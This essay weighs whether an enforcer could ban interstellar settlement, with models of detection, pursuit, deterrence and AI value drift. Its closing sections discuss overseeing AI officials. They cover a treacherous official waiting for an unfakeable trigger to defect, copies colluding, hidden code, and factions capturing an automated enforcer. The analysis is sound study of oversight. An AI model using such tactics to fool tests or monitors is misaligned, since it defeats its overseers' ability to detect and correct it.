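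If the enforcer did decay, people might at least outlive it. Hanson thinks a world government of any existing kind would probably not last long, since such governments become less competent and less accountable as they grow. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries about what would happen if someone solved that problem. His own proposal, futarchy, might solve it. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals, and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while the culture it protected drifted and the population shrank "comfortably toward extinction".

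Competent government is less dangerous if there are many governments. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson predicts that societies that use it to pursue harmful goals will decline faster, while those that use it to pursue good ones will flourish. He expects a painful transition but a good long-run result, because the successful societies would spread. With only one government, the result would depend on whether its first choice of goals was good.

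If the ban on expansion must be permanent, a defender of the singleton will have difficulty finding a middle ground between decay and excessive competence. An enforcer that decays cannot keep the ban, and one competent enough to keep it for a million years could keep it for just as long even if the ban was a mistake.

### A ban on leaving

If a world government allowed space settlement, its colonies might become independent and restore correctives on Bostrom's list: rivals, places to which people could emigrate, and examples of other ways to live. A ban on settlement would prevent this. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Under such a ban, their descendants could not do so either.

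A bad government would also have selfish reasons to keep the ban, such as protecting its leaders from the threat to their status that Hanson mentions in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. Suppose people banned settlement because they feared a disaster that could spread between stars, and physicists later proved such a disaster impossible. A good enforcer would then lift the ban, but a bad one would have strong reasons to suppress the proof, and people at home might have no independent physicists to consult.

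Even so, a very long ban might do only limited damage if it eventually ended. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, judges a dystopia by whether humanity still has its chance of a good future afterwards, not by how long it lasted. If that chance remains, the period was "a dark age in our story" and not an existential catastrophe. A ban that collapsed after 10,000 years could be such a dark age, since nearly all the stars would still be there. But confinement to one star system makes it more likely that something would destroy civilisation while the ban still held, which would be a catastrophe in Ord's sense.

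A refuge could help only in limited ways. Colonists in the nearest star system could describe their lives by radio, and the news would reach Earth in a little over four years. That would provide the outside comparison that Caplan considers so important. But few people could afford to join the colonists, and an expedition to free Earth would take decades to arrive and might then face a much larger industry. Colonies could even make tyranny on Earth more likely if Deudney is right that fear of them would push a world government towards it. Crawford hopes that a federation would remove this fear, but a colony would be less of a refuge if the federation had real power over its members.

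### How bad would competition be?

The risk of tyranny might still be worth taking if unrestrained competition were almost certain to destroy everything of value. Even Carlsmith, who worries about locust-like values, is unsure that it would. His locusts would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and fight one another, so they would probably be extremely intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a locust civilisation would contain a great deal of consciousness. Competition might also produce a changing variety of strategies and ways of life, rather than repeat the same thing across every galaxy.

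Carlsmith is less hopeful about other goods. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but he finds that harder to believe. Locusts would cooperate when it benefited them, but would have little reason to be kind to the weak. He doubts that beauty follows from function, remarking that missiles "are not actually that beautiful". If power and goodness differ at all, strong enough selection for power should eventually separate them. He suggests people might feel about a locust future much as they now feel about nature, which some are unenthusiastic about and others see as a mix of good and bad.

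Carlsmith's fears about preventing competition are similar to Caplan's and Hanson's. He warns that people who support top-down control usually imagine their favourite version of it, but may get a totalitarian one, or a stagnant and uniform one that suppresses newcomers as guilds and monopolies do. He still thinks some limits are justified, at least on locusts, because unconstrained competition could plausibly be "really, really bad". This falls far short of supporting non-expansion, since a rule against creating locusts would leave everyone else free to settle the stars.

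A commenter on the talk thought even this was too pessimistic. The commenter put the chance of defence dominance, in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it, at perhaps 80%, and inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. This calculation is too simple because it assumes that locusts take everything if defence is weak and nothing if it is strong, when even a strong defence would not stop them from reaching empty stars first. The commenter also agreed that people would need serious precautions while they were unsure about defence.

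Hanson is more at ease with competition than Carlsmith is. He argues that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and that the creatures with brains it produced, including about a hundred billion humans, have on average had lives worth living. They could get much of what they wanted because their wants changed along with their circumstances. Hanson expects this to continue and can accept it. He would not think it worth a desperate gamble to stop his descendants from coming to communicate by text and losing most of their interest in music. He would consider handing everything to one all-powerful ruler only if he was quite sure that every alternative was nearly worthless.

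The record is evidence, but it is biased. Only a history that produced minds could contain anyone to observe it, so people would find such a record even if competition usually destroyed minds or never created them. Many people would also dispute that the average animal has had a life worth living, since most wild animals die very young. And Bostrom fears that competition could take minds apart and discard the conscious pieces, which evolution has never been able to do. Hanson's argument therefore supports the claim that competition need not be a disaster more than it supports any prediction about minds made of software.

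In a December 2025 talk about a future with trillions of competing AI systems, the AI researcher Millidge tried to specify when competition preserves recognisable values. He began with plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single perfect species has replaced the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others. And when one species becomes common, the others gain from evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage.

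Millidge thinks that human values arose in much the same way. Groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. He gives several conditions for this to happen again. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can overcome any one of them. They need opportunities for mutual gain, good communication, and repeated dealings with others who remember what they did. They must be able to catch and punish defectors. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, because in his view rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for minds that can't work this out every time.

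Advanced AI might violate any of these conditions. One system could become stronger than all the others combined, or systems could merge instead of trading. Commenters also warned that cooperation among machines need not include humans, or any conscious being. One compared the result to a world of corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but which nobody values for their own sake. Another thought evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts were as different from human ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

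Distance would make Millidge's conditions harder to meet. Powers in one star system can talk within hours and can expect to deal with one another again. Colonists at a frontier like the one Hanson models may never meet the same neighbour twice, and they gain most by moving on. If Millidge is right, competition is most benign among powers that stay close together, so his argument supports having many powers at home much more strongly than it supports letting them expand.

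Millidge also suspects that competition may end in a singleton anyway. Minds might find it advantageous to join a growing "super-mind", and once all had joined, the merger would be irreversible. Refusing to build an enforcer would then only postpone one. The delay could still be worthwhile, because a super-mind that grew by attracting members would have to offer values they could accept, unlike an enforcer that won by force.

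### Can a temporary enforcer do a permanent job?

If permanence is the main danger, an obvious remedy is to give the enforcer a fixed term. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. The term might be 20 years or a fixed amount of computation, which would make more sense if machines did most of the thinking. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

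MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. This is good evidence that temporary terms make an institution easier to start and revise, but not that a powerful institution will shut down on time, since Intelsat replaced its temporary agreements with permanent ones and never had the power to stop its members from leaving.

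Some people hope that strong enforcement would be needed only temporarily. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay against global surveillance, one commenter suggested that humanity may be entering a "time of perils" and that unusually strong controls might be right until it ended. The essay's author doubted that governments would use such powers well, and pointed out that nearly every country keeps wasteful farm subsidies because a small, active group benefits from them. An enforcer's staff and allies would likewise be a small, active group that benefits from renewing its term.

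A more basic problem is that the danger a non-expansion policy guards against never ends. With a 20-year term, a million years of restraint would require 50,000 renewals. If people renewed the enforcer 99% of the time, the chance of restraint lasting 1,000 years would be about 61%, but the chance of it lasting 10,000 years would be only 0.7%. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, each renewal could have at most a one in 475,000 chance of failing, and a vote that predictable would hardly give people a choice. Longer terms would make restraint more likely to last but would weaken the safeguard. With 10,000-year terms, each renewal could fail one time in a thousand for the same 90% chance, but people might have to live with a bad enforcer for 10,000 years before they could remove it.

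The planned switch-off of the nightwatchmen avoids this difficulty because Forethought would retire them when settlement was complete, not on a fixed date, and by then there would be little left for them to prevent. An enforcer of non-expansion could stop guarding distant galaxies once they had drifted out of reach, though that would take many billions of years. But it would have to guard the Milky Way for as long as anyone wanted to settle it, because gravity holds the Galaxy together and would keep its unsettled stars within reach.

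Regularly replacing the enforcer while keeping the ban would prevent any one ruler from becoming permanent, and a new enforcer might correct its predecessor's abuses. But somebody would need the power to remove an enforcer that refused to go, and whoever had that power would be the real singleton. The ban would also be no easier to challenge.

A temporary enforcer could still lead to permanent restraint if people stopped wanting to expand before its term ended. They might come to share values that favoured staying at home, or discover that settlement was too dangerous for anyone to attempt. The enforcer would have prevented expansion until they agreed, and their agreement would maintain the restraint afterwards. MacAskill wants to delay the settlement of space so that people can decide later what to do with it, and temporary institutions suit that purpose much better than they suit a permanent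 ban.

### Which probabilities decide

An essay on LessWrong describes the choice as a trade between risks. A world government would make war, pandemics and dangerous technologies easier to control, but a stable tyranny would itself be an existential risk. A similar comparison is possible for non-expansion. Count peaceful restraint as zero. Let G be the gain if expansion turns out well, B the loss if it turns out badly, and T the loss from a permanent tyranny at home. Let c be the chance that expansion would turn out badly if it happened, and p the chance that many powers would hold to restraint without an enforcer. The expected value of having no enforcer is then

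(1 − p)[(1 − c)G − cB].

Suppose that an enforcer would always prevent expansion but would become a permanent tyranny with probability t. Its expected value is −tT, so it is the better choice only if

(1 − p)[cB − (1 − c)G] > tT.

If bad expansion and tyranny are equally terrible (B = T = 100), the highest acceptable chance of tyranny is as follows.

| Chance that expansion goes badly (c) | Gain from good expansion (G) | Highest acceptable t if p = 0 | Highest acceptable t if p = 50% |
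| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 10 | 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 100 | None | None |
| 60% | 100 | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 40% |

Whether to accept an enforcer depends most on how valuable good expansion would be. Someone who thinks good expansion would be as good as bad expansion would be bad should reject even a perfectly safe enforcer, unless expansion is more likely than not to go badly. This is a reason to doubt non-expansion itself, so it also applies to a voluntary pact. The risk of tyranny decides the question only for people who already think restraint is better than the expansion they expect.

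Setting B equal to T is questionable, though. A tyranny confined to one star system could harm only the people who lived there, while cruelty that spread across billions of galaxies might harm vastly more. If all lives count equally, B and G could both be so much larger than T that tyranny at home would barely affect the result. The failure to fear would then be an enforcer that abandoned non-expansion and spread its own tyranny to the stars. If the chance of that is x, and T is small enough to ignore, the condition becomes

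(1 − p)[cB − (1 − c)G] > xB.

With G and p both at zero, this reduces to c > x. Someone who thinks expansion has a 20% chance of going badly and no benefit otherwise should refuse any enforcer with more than a 20% chance of becoming a conqueror.

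## Whether defectors can be caught and stopped across interstellar distances

An enforcer can't act against a defector until it learns of the defection, and neither the news nor the response can travel faster than light. The resulting delay is hours within the Solar System but years or centuries between stars, and a new colony can grow during that time. Once it has grown enough, the enforcer may be unable to remove it.

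### How much a colony grows before a reply

Suppose a defector settles a star 100 light years from the enforcer and doubles its industrial capacity every ten years. Light from the first construction work takes 100 years to reach the enforcer, and a laser beam fired in reply takes another 100. In those 200 years the colony's capacity doubles 20 times, making it about a million times larger. Ships would arrive even later. The table shows how many times larger the colony would be when the reply arrived.

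| Distance | Reply at the speed of light | Reply at half the speed of light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.4 light years | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 20 light years | 16 times | 64 times |
| 50 light years | 1,000 times | 33,000 times |
| 100 light years | 1 million times | 1 billion times |

At this rate, the colony probably wouldn't run out of local resources first. If it began with humanity's present energy use, about 2 × 10^13 watts, and increased that a millionfold, it would still use only a twenty-millionth of the output of a star like the Sun. It could keep doubling its energy use for another 240 years before reaching the star's full output.

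Growth could also be much faster than that. Stone, in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, guesses that an advanced actor could build a full Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that captures most of a star's light, in between 20 and 60 years. A commenter thought even this was too slow, because a billion-kilogram colony that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years. On any of these estimates, a colony 100 light years away would have run out of room to grow, and would control its star's energy output, before the enforcer knew it existed.

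For a response to arrive before the swarm is finished, the distance d in light years must satisfy

d + d/v < τ,

where v is the speed of the response as a fraction of the speed of light and τ is the time in years that the swarm takes to build. This gives the following maximum distances.

| Time to build the swarm | Response at light speed | At half light speed | At a tenth of light speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
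| 4 years | 2 light years | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20 years | 10 light years | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| 60 years | 30 light years | 20 | 5.5 |

Ships flying at a tenth of the speed of light would reach even the nearest star in time only if the swarm took more than 48 years. If it took four years, no response could reach any star in time.

As Bostrom noted, growth can't stay exponential once a colony has to spread to other stars. Near the Sun there are roughly 0.004 stars per cubic light year, so a sphere with a radius of r light years contains about 0.017r³ stars, or some 17,000 within 100 light years and 134,000 within 200. Even at light speed, a colony would multiply its territory by only eight in its second century of expansion, whereas doubling every ten years would multiply it by about a thousand. An enforcer confined to its home system still could not keep up with this growth, though one that was also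 expanding might.

### Pursuing a ship in flight

The enforcer is much better off if somebody sees the ship leave, because it can then use the whole of the ship's travel time. If a ship has a head start of T years and flies at speed u, a pursuer flying at speed v catches it after

uT / (v − u) years.

If a ship left a century ago at 1% of the speed of light, pursuers flying at 10% would catch it in about 11 years, when it was only a quarter of the way to the nearest star. If the ship flew at 10% and the pursuers at 11%, with the same head start, the chase would take 1,000 years. By then the ship could have passed dozens of stars and left a colony at any of them.

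A laser beam could reach the faster ship in about 11 years, but the enforcer would have to aim at where it expected the ship to be. A ship can protect itself by flying an unpredictable course (*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, 2025).

The same paper gives a reason not to enforce restraint from fast patrol ships. Time passes more slowly aboard them, so events elsewhere seem to speed up. In an extreme case, a vessel heading for Earth so fast that its clocks ran 10,000 times slower than Earth's would see all of human civilisation develop in less than a year. At 99.5% of the speed of light, a crew would age only about 20 years while a colony had 200 years to build. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* argues that travellers threatened by such sudden rivals would have strong reasons to hide or to strike first. Defectors who fled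 at that speed would have the same reasons.

Punishment also becomes harder to justify as the delay grows. If people still live for about a century, a force that arrives after 300 years will punish the founders' distant descendants, who neither agreed to the ban nor chose to break it. Founders who lived as software might still be alive, but they would have had 300 years to prepare.

### Attack and defence between stars

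Once the response arrives, its success depends on whether interstellar war favours the attacker or the defender. Nobody has fought such a war, so any answer relies on physics and guesswork.

Planets are very exposed to interstellar attack. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. A telescope like Hubble might spot a large probe heading for Earth at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before it hit. A laser would give no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the beam itself.

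Smaller targets can avoid a beam by moving. An enforcer 100 light years away sees a habitat as it was a century ago, and its beam takes another century to arrive. If the habitat changes its speed by just one metre per second in an unpredictable direction, it can drift more than 6 million kilometres from its expected position in those 200 years. At the distance of the nearest star, the same change produces a drift of only about 280,000 kilometres, so dodging protects close neighbours less well. Missiles can correct their aim as they approach, but the defender only has to push them off course. Troops or settlers have to slow down to arrive, and a braking rocket points its exhaust towards its destination, which could warn the defenders.

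Stone concludes that defence has the advantage once both sides have Dyson swarms. An attacker using the whole output of its star could be held off by a defender using 20% of a similar star, and perhaps as little as 5%. Stone gives several reasons:

- A field of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and warn the defender of the rest.
- The defender can react in real time with resources close at hand, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space.
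- An attacker 100 light years away can't know what defences its weapons will meet, and has to wait another century to learn whether they worked. It must therefore send enough to destroy everything at once.
- Replacing damaged collectors is probably cheaper than destroying them from another star.
- The attacker has to hold the system afterwards, and surviving defenders might be waiting outside it to return and rebuild.

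These reasons apply to a mature system that is always on guard. Stone thinks fights between spacecraft favour the attacker, and that a new settlement would be vulnerable for perhaps its first 20 years. Biological people would also be far easier to kill than a swarm run by machines. In an earlier essay, Stone expected attackers to win at the limits of technology, because a self-copying probe could study any defence and redesign itself to beat it. Such a large change of mind suggests the 20% figure is a rough guess.

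Carlsmith says people often tell him they are sure that space warfare favours defence. Their confidence surprises him, and he doesn't claim to know the physics himself. The commenter on his talk who put the chance of defence dominance at 80% reasoned that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of what they yield. The commenter also acknowledged that the most efficient large structures may be too clumsy to dodge attacks, in which case a defender might have to give up much of its star's output to stay safe. The anonymous review *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* finds physical errors in one detailed case for defence, mostly to do with lasers and shielding, but concludes that defence probably still has the advantage. On this evidence, defence dominance between mature systems is more likely than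 not, but a policy meant to last for ever shouldn't depend on it.

### Would an enforcer dare to strike?

An enforcer that could destroy a colony might still hold back for fear of retaliation. Korhonen applies the lessons of the Cold War to conflicts between stars, including those between colonies and their home worlds. He argues that rational powers should avoid unprovoked attacks because they could never be sure of destroying everything that might hit back. Planners have treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter a nuclear power. Deterrence might be safer between stars than it was on Earth, since weapons would take decades or centuries to arrive and nobody would need to keep forces ready to launch immediately.

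If Korhonen is right, a colony could protect itself long before it had a complete swarm, because it would need only enough fast projectiles to threaten the home system's planets. The threat would also be unequal, because defectors who had spread to several stars could survive losing one, while everyone who kept to the ban would be living in a single system. Korhonen thinks that fear makes a civilisation confined to one system the most likely to strike first, and a power that has given up expansion would be confined in this way.

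*Colder Wars* argues instead that mutual deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. That would hardly help enforce the ban, because although the enforcer might be more willing to attack, so would the colony, and the enforcer's side is the more concentrated target.

Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that any agent considering a first strike can never be certain it has found everyone else. In Dam's model, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible has located a neighbour and must decide whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. A hidden third party might attack the agent for striking, or help it for holding back.

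In one example the neighbour is known to attack at every step after the first, and each attack has a 99% chance of destroying the agent. The agent's own strike works 90% of the time, and it has a 90% chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it. Over three steps, it can expect to survive for 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking looks like the obvious choice. But Dam proves that it is sure to remain the better choice only if the agent thinks the probability of a hidden party acting is no more than

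m / (m + a(n − 1)).

Here m is the advantage of striking when no hidden party acts (0.722), a is the chance of getting through a quiet step (0.9), and n is the number of steps after the first (2). These values give a threshold of 44.5%, which falls to 3.9% if n is 200.

An enforcer that has found one colony has good reason to suspect there are others, so it could easily be above the threshold. Striking could still be the right choice there, depending on what the enforcer believes the hidden parties would do. An enforcer might also risk its own survival to keep the ban, which Dam's agent would never do. But the result does undermine the argument that a colony's hostility is enough to justify attacking it.

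### Owned stars and empty ones

Because a strong defence protects only what somebody already holds, its consequences for a ban depend on whether a star has an owner.

| | Resources somebody owns | Resources nobody owns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence favoured | Restrained powers can keep their home, and settled defectors can keep their colony | Whoever arrives first keeps them, so one missed launch can end the ban for good |
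| Attack favoured | Nobody is secure, and restrained powers are in most danger if expansionists outgrow them | Arriving first gives no lasting claim, so an enforcer can clear settlers out while it is still stronger |

If defence is easier than attack, people who only want to be left alone have less reason to want a singleton. People who want the Galaxy left empty could most easily remove settlers if attack were easier, but their own home would then be least safe.

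Even a power that only wants to be left alone would need a large defensive advantage. If a defender can hold off an attacker with five times its resources, a power with one star is safe from an attacker with four stars but at risk from one with six. Stone's higher estimate raises the limit to 20 stars, but an expansionist could find that many within about 11 light years. Conquest could also be worthwhile. An attacker that spent the output of 20 stars for a century would use 2,000 star-years of energy to gain a star that might shine for billions of years. The restrained power would be safer if the expansionist had other enemies, or could still claim empty stars with far fewer resources.

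Forethought points out that if defence is strong, a system could create suffering on an astronomical scale and its neighbours might be unable to stop it. Some weapons, though, would defeat any defence. If someone could trigger vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space, it would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### Could any central authority keep the peace?

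In a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that no central authority could keep the peace across space. Torres expected colonists to become many species with different minds, values and politics. These species would struggle to trust one another and would have weapons able to destroy their neighbours. A state keeps order on Earth partly because it can respond to violence quickly, which a "cosmic Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, could not do over interstellar distances. Torres doubted that deterrence could keep the peace instead, and concluded that humanity should delay colonisation and perhaps avoid it altogether.

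The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in the same journal in 2019. He agreed that the risk of vast suffering belongs in any discussion of humanity's future in space, but found Torres's Hobbesian picture unpersuasive. He argued that colonisation is humanity's only long-term option, so the greater danger is that people will take such pessimism too seriously and delay or prevent colonisation.

Torres is right about an authority that sends its police from a distant capital. The argument is weaker against guards who travel with the settlers, as Forethought proposes. It also depends on attack being fairly easy, and the distances that slow the police slow invaders too. If mature systems can defend themselves with few resources, many of them could live side by side without a Leviathan, and Ćirković's optimism looks more reasonable. But his reply is mostly about whether colonisation is worth the risk.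 Someone could accept all of it and still agree with Torres that nobody could call a distant colony back. Like Millidge's conditions for benign competition, Torres's argument is a reason to prefer powers that stay close together.

### Stopping a launch before it happens

An enforcer can wait to act until after a ship departs if the ship is slow and someone saw it leave, or if the colony is very close and takes a long time to build. Otherwise, it has to act before the ship leaves.

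Watching nearby stars for signs of settlement would not be enough to stop a defector in time. Stone describes a published plan for building a Dyson swarm in which 99% of the material is mined in the last four years of a 31-year project. If a colony at the nearest star followed that timetable, the light showing its mining 1% complete would take 4.4 years to reach Earth, and by then the mining would be over.

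A ring of sensors around the Solar System might do better. On Korhonen's figures, a telescope like Hubble could detect the heat of a large probe from 10 to 20 astronomical units (AU) away, where 1 AU is the distance between the Earth and the Sun. With a range of 15 AU, covering a sphere with a radius of 100 AU around the Sun would take at least 180 such telescopes, and a sphere ten times wider would take a hundred times as many. Each would have to search the whole sky around it continuously, which Hubble was not designed to do, and a small, cold probe could still go undetected.

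Most of the effort to enforce Hanson's ban would therefore have to go into monitoring at home. Energy use would be a poor guide to who is preparing a launch. A one-tonne ship at a tenth of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10^17 joules of kinetic energy, equal to six hours of humanity's present consumption. Using that much energy would be hard to hide today, but a civilisation that captured a thousandth of the Sun's output would use the same amount in about a microsecond. Inspectors would instead have to search factories for machines able to copy themselves, and inspect any laser or launcher powerful enough to send them away.

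They would also have to look often. Stone thinks a company could pass off the early stages of a Dyson swarm as asteroid mining, since thin collectors turned edge-on would be almost invisible from Earth and others could sit on the far side of the Sun. Stone gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and doesn't expect the swarm to stay hidden for long. But even a short time might be enough, because on Stone's figures a swarm that feeds its output back into construction grows about 80-fold in four years. A rival that noticed a $500 million project after four years would have to spend $40 billion to match it.

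Control of the Sun's energy would make a ban much easier to enforce. Stone argues that the owner of even a primitive swarm could stop others from leaving. A ship pushed by lasers needs a beam to speed up and might need one to slow down, and the owner could block either. A crew using rockets would probably take around a century to reach the nearest star, which would give faster pursuers plenty of time to catch up.

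Several powers could do all of this without a singleton by sharing the sensors, inspecting one another's factories and intercepting any suspicious ship within days. They would need to start before any one of them controlled most of the Sun's energy, because that power could then refuse inspection and launch whatever it liked.

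## Whether the enforcer would keep its own purpose

Even an enforcer able to stop every launch would fail if it no longer tried to. Non-expansion might have to last for millions of years, and in that time the enforcer's aims could gradually move away from its founders' intentions, a process called value drift. This could happen in at least four ways. The enforcer could introduce errors into its rules as it copied them. It could keep the same rules but begin to interpret them differently. A faction could take control of it. Or the parts of the enforcer that were best at gaining power could slowly replace those that were best at enforcement.

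In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the fullest argument that an institution could avoid all this. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that with AGI, people could build institutions that pursued almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their argument applies quite directly to non-expansion, because they expect a dominant institution to stop others from leaving its domain to settle empty space.

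### Copying the rules

Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Written rules last longer but leave gaps. The Bible still influences people, but nobody can ask its writers about technologies they never imagined. With AGI, founders could preserve whole minds that understood in detail what the rules were for. Assadi adds that AI officials need not age or die, that people could copy them like any other program, and that if their goals drifted, someone might be able to reset them to an earlier state.

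Software is also easy to copy exactly. The simplest way to preserve it is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and correct any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between daily checks, and that these errors are independent. With nine copies, the majority would be wrong about a bit only if it flipped in at least five of them on the same day. The chance of that is about 126 × (10^-6)^5, or roughly one in 10^28. An enforcer whose mind took up 10^15 bits would then have about a 0.005% chance of even one uncorrected error in a million years. More efficient codes need much less duplication, and similar methods can correct errors in computation as well as in storage.

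A disaster could destroy a whole copy, so the copies should be far apart. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that a few copies are enough if the losses are independent and someone replaces each lost copy. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of loss per century. If the institution kept two copies by century 100, three by century 1,000, and one more each time its age grew tenfold, it would have a good chance of never losing them all, and would need only six after 100 million years. Sandberg and Armstrong expect dangers that threaten every copy together to matter much more in practice than independent losses.

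### Interpreting the rules

Copying a rule exactly does not settle how the enforcer will interpret it. The enforcer has to keep learning about new ways to build and hide probes, and learning can change a mind's values. Human values seem to be a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that the same may be true of AGI. Error correction would not prevent learning from changing these values.

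Suppose the rule is that nobody may settle beyond the Solar System. Someone asks to send a telescope to another star, then a machine that can repair the telescope, then a machine that can build replacements for both. Each request goes only slightly further than the one before, but the last machine might be able to fill a galaxy. Some other rules would be even harder to apply, because an inspector can at least measure whether a machine has crossed a line in space. The space supplement to *AI 2040 Plan A*, as quoted in a comment on the scenario, suggests that even an advanced superintelligence might need time to reflect before it could define torture and slavery precisely.

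The founders would also have to decide whether the enforcer should follow the letter of the rule or its purpose. An enforcer that followed the letter would allow any loophole the drafters had not foreseen, while one that followed the purpose might decide to break the rule. For example, if the founders banned settlement to prevent suffering, and the enforcer later discovered suffering on distant planets, it could conclude that it ought to send an expedition.

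*AGI and Lock-in* proposes leaving hard cases to a copy of the original mind that has had no time to drift. The institution would store the copy unaltered, start it up when a question arose, and tell it only what it needed to know. For important decisions, it would start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. It would be a warning sign if their answers depended on the order, or if a fresh copy, given a fair summary of an experienced official's decision, was confident that the decision broke a rule the founders never wanted broken.

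The summary is the weak point. According to a footnote, anyone who leaves out some of the crucial facts can easily make a good decision sound terrible, and it is presumably just as easy to make a terrible decision sound good. The problem gets worse as the world changes, because a judge from the first century of the ban would need a lot of explanation to rule on a machine from the ten-thousandth century, and the more it learned, the less it would resemble the original. If the fresh judges could not agree, the institution could choose an option that was certainly not catastrophic, which for an enforcer of non-expansion would usually mean refusing the launch.

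Staying in the Solar System makes it easier for an enforcer to interpret its goals consistently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution with complex goals would do best to have one central source interpret them, because officials who each kept their own version might drift apart and come into conflict. An official within the Solar System could get an answer from that source within hours, but a guard on the far side of the Galaxy would be too far away to consult it and would have to decide for itself.

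### Watching the officials

Most decisions would never reach a judge, so experienced officials would need supervision too. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests resetting them often and having less experienced copies check their work. Bostrom's "safety pacts", which let trusted overseers reverse a change to a mind, could serve the same purpose whenever the enforcer upgraded itself.

Safety pacts should work well against sudden changes but less well against gradual ones. If an overseer accepted any upgrade that weakened the enforcer's commitment by no more than 1%, 69 upgrades could halve it. The overseers could prevent this by comparing every new version with the original instead of the previous one, but then they would face the same difficulty as the judge who no longer understands the world. The effects of a change might also appear only after the period for reversing it had ended.

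*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) is more pessimistic. It expresses a "strong feeling" that neither having one AI guard another's goals nor having several watch one another will work for AI at or above human level. It also argues that human goals are so ambiguous and changeable that an exact copy of them in a machine would probably not be coherent. This is a more serious problem for a machine meant to do everything people want than for an enforcer with one narrow rule. The doubt about mutual watching is harder to dismiss, since the watchers could drift in the same direction as those they watch.

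Supervisors could also test officials in simulated crises, which would work as long as the officials could not tell a test from the real thing. But some situations are easy to recognise and almost impossible to fake. For example, a treacherous official could wait to act until it saw the prime factors of an enormous number, which no tester could calculate. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore relies partly on tools for reading an AI's thoughts directly, and considers it more likely than not that people could eventually build AGI transparent enough for these tools to be useful.

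Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could probably eliminate almost any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they have no argument that rules out every source. They are describing what people could eventually build. Forethought acknowledged in August 2026 that present systems still fall short of the guaranteed behaviour nightwatchmen would need.

### Capture by a faction

Past rulers have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders or join a coup. An institution run by loyal AI would not need them, so it would be much harder to overthrow. But soldiers who can refuse orders also protect against tyranny. A faction that gained control of an automated enforcer would not have to persuade anyone else to obey.

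The easiest way to gain control might be through whoever can change the rules. A group that could forge or dictate the updates sent to Forethought's nightwatchmen would not have to defeat any of them.

A faction could also corrupt the enforcer's design before anyone switched it on. The warhead-inspection program that cheated in the Underhanded C Contest showed that experts can miss hidden code. In a footnote, Assadi reports Lennart Heim's view that the winning trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Heim also warned that such a proof would not stop one party from exploiting a specification that the others had misunderstood.

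Research on nuclear security provides some evidence about guards who become the threat. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks betrayal by an insider is unlikely on any given day but likely over time, according to Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (2017). *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

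In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan argued that adding guards to nuclear sites may make them less secure. If each guard has a 1% chance of turning traitor, ten guards have about a 10% chance of including at least one traitor, and a hundred have a 63% chance. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, agreed that more guards make a traitor more likely, but pointed out that a larger force can also keep two people present wherever one person alone could cause a catastrophe. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-man rule.

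Suppose the hundred guards work in fifty pairs, and a breach happens only if both members of a pair are traitors. If partners turn traitor independently, the chance of a breach is 0.5%, much lower than for ten guards working alone. But if each traitor had a one-in-ten chance of winning over an honest partner, the chance of a breach would rise to about 10%, and the pairs would be no safer than the ten lone guards. Two copies of the same AI would make especially poor partners, because an argument that corrupted one would probably corrupt the other.

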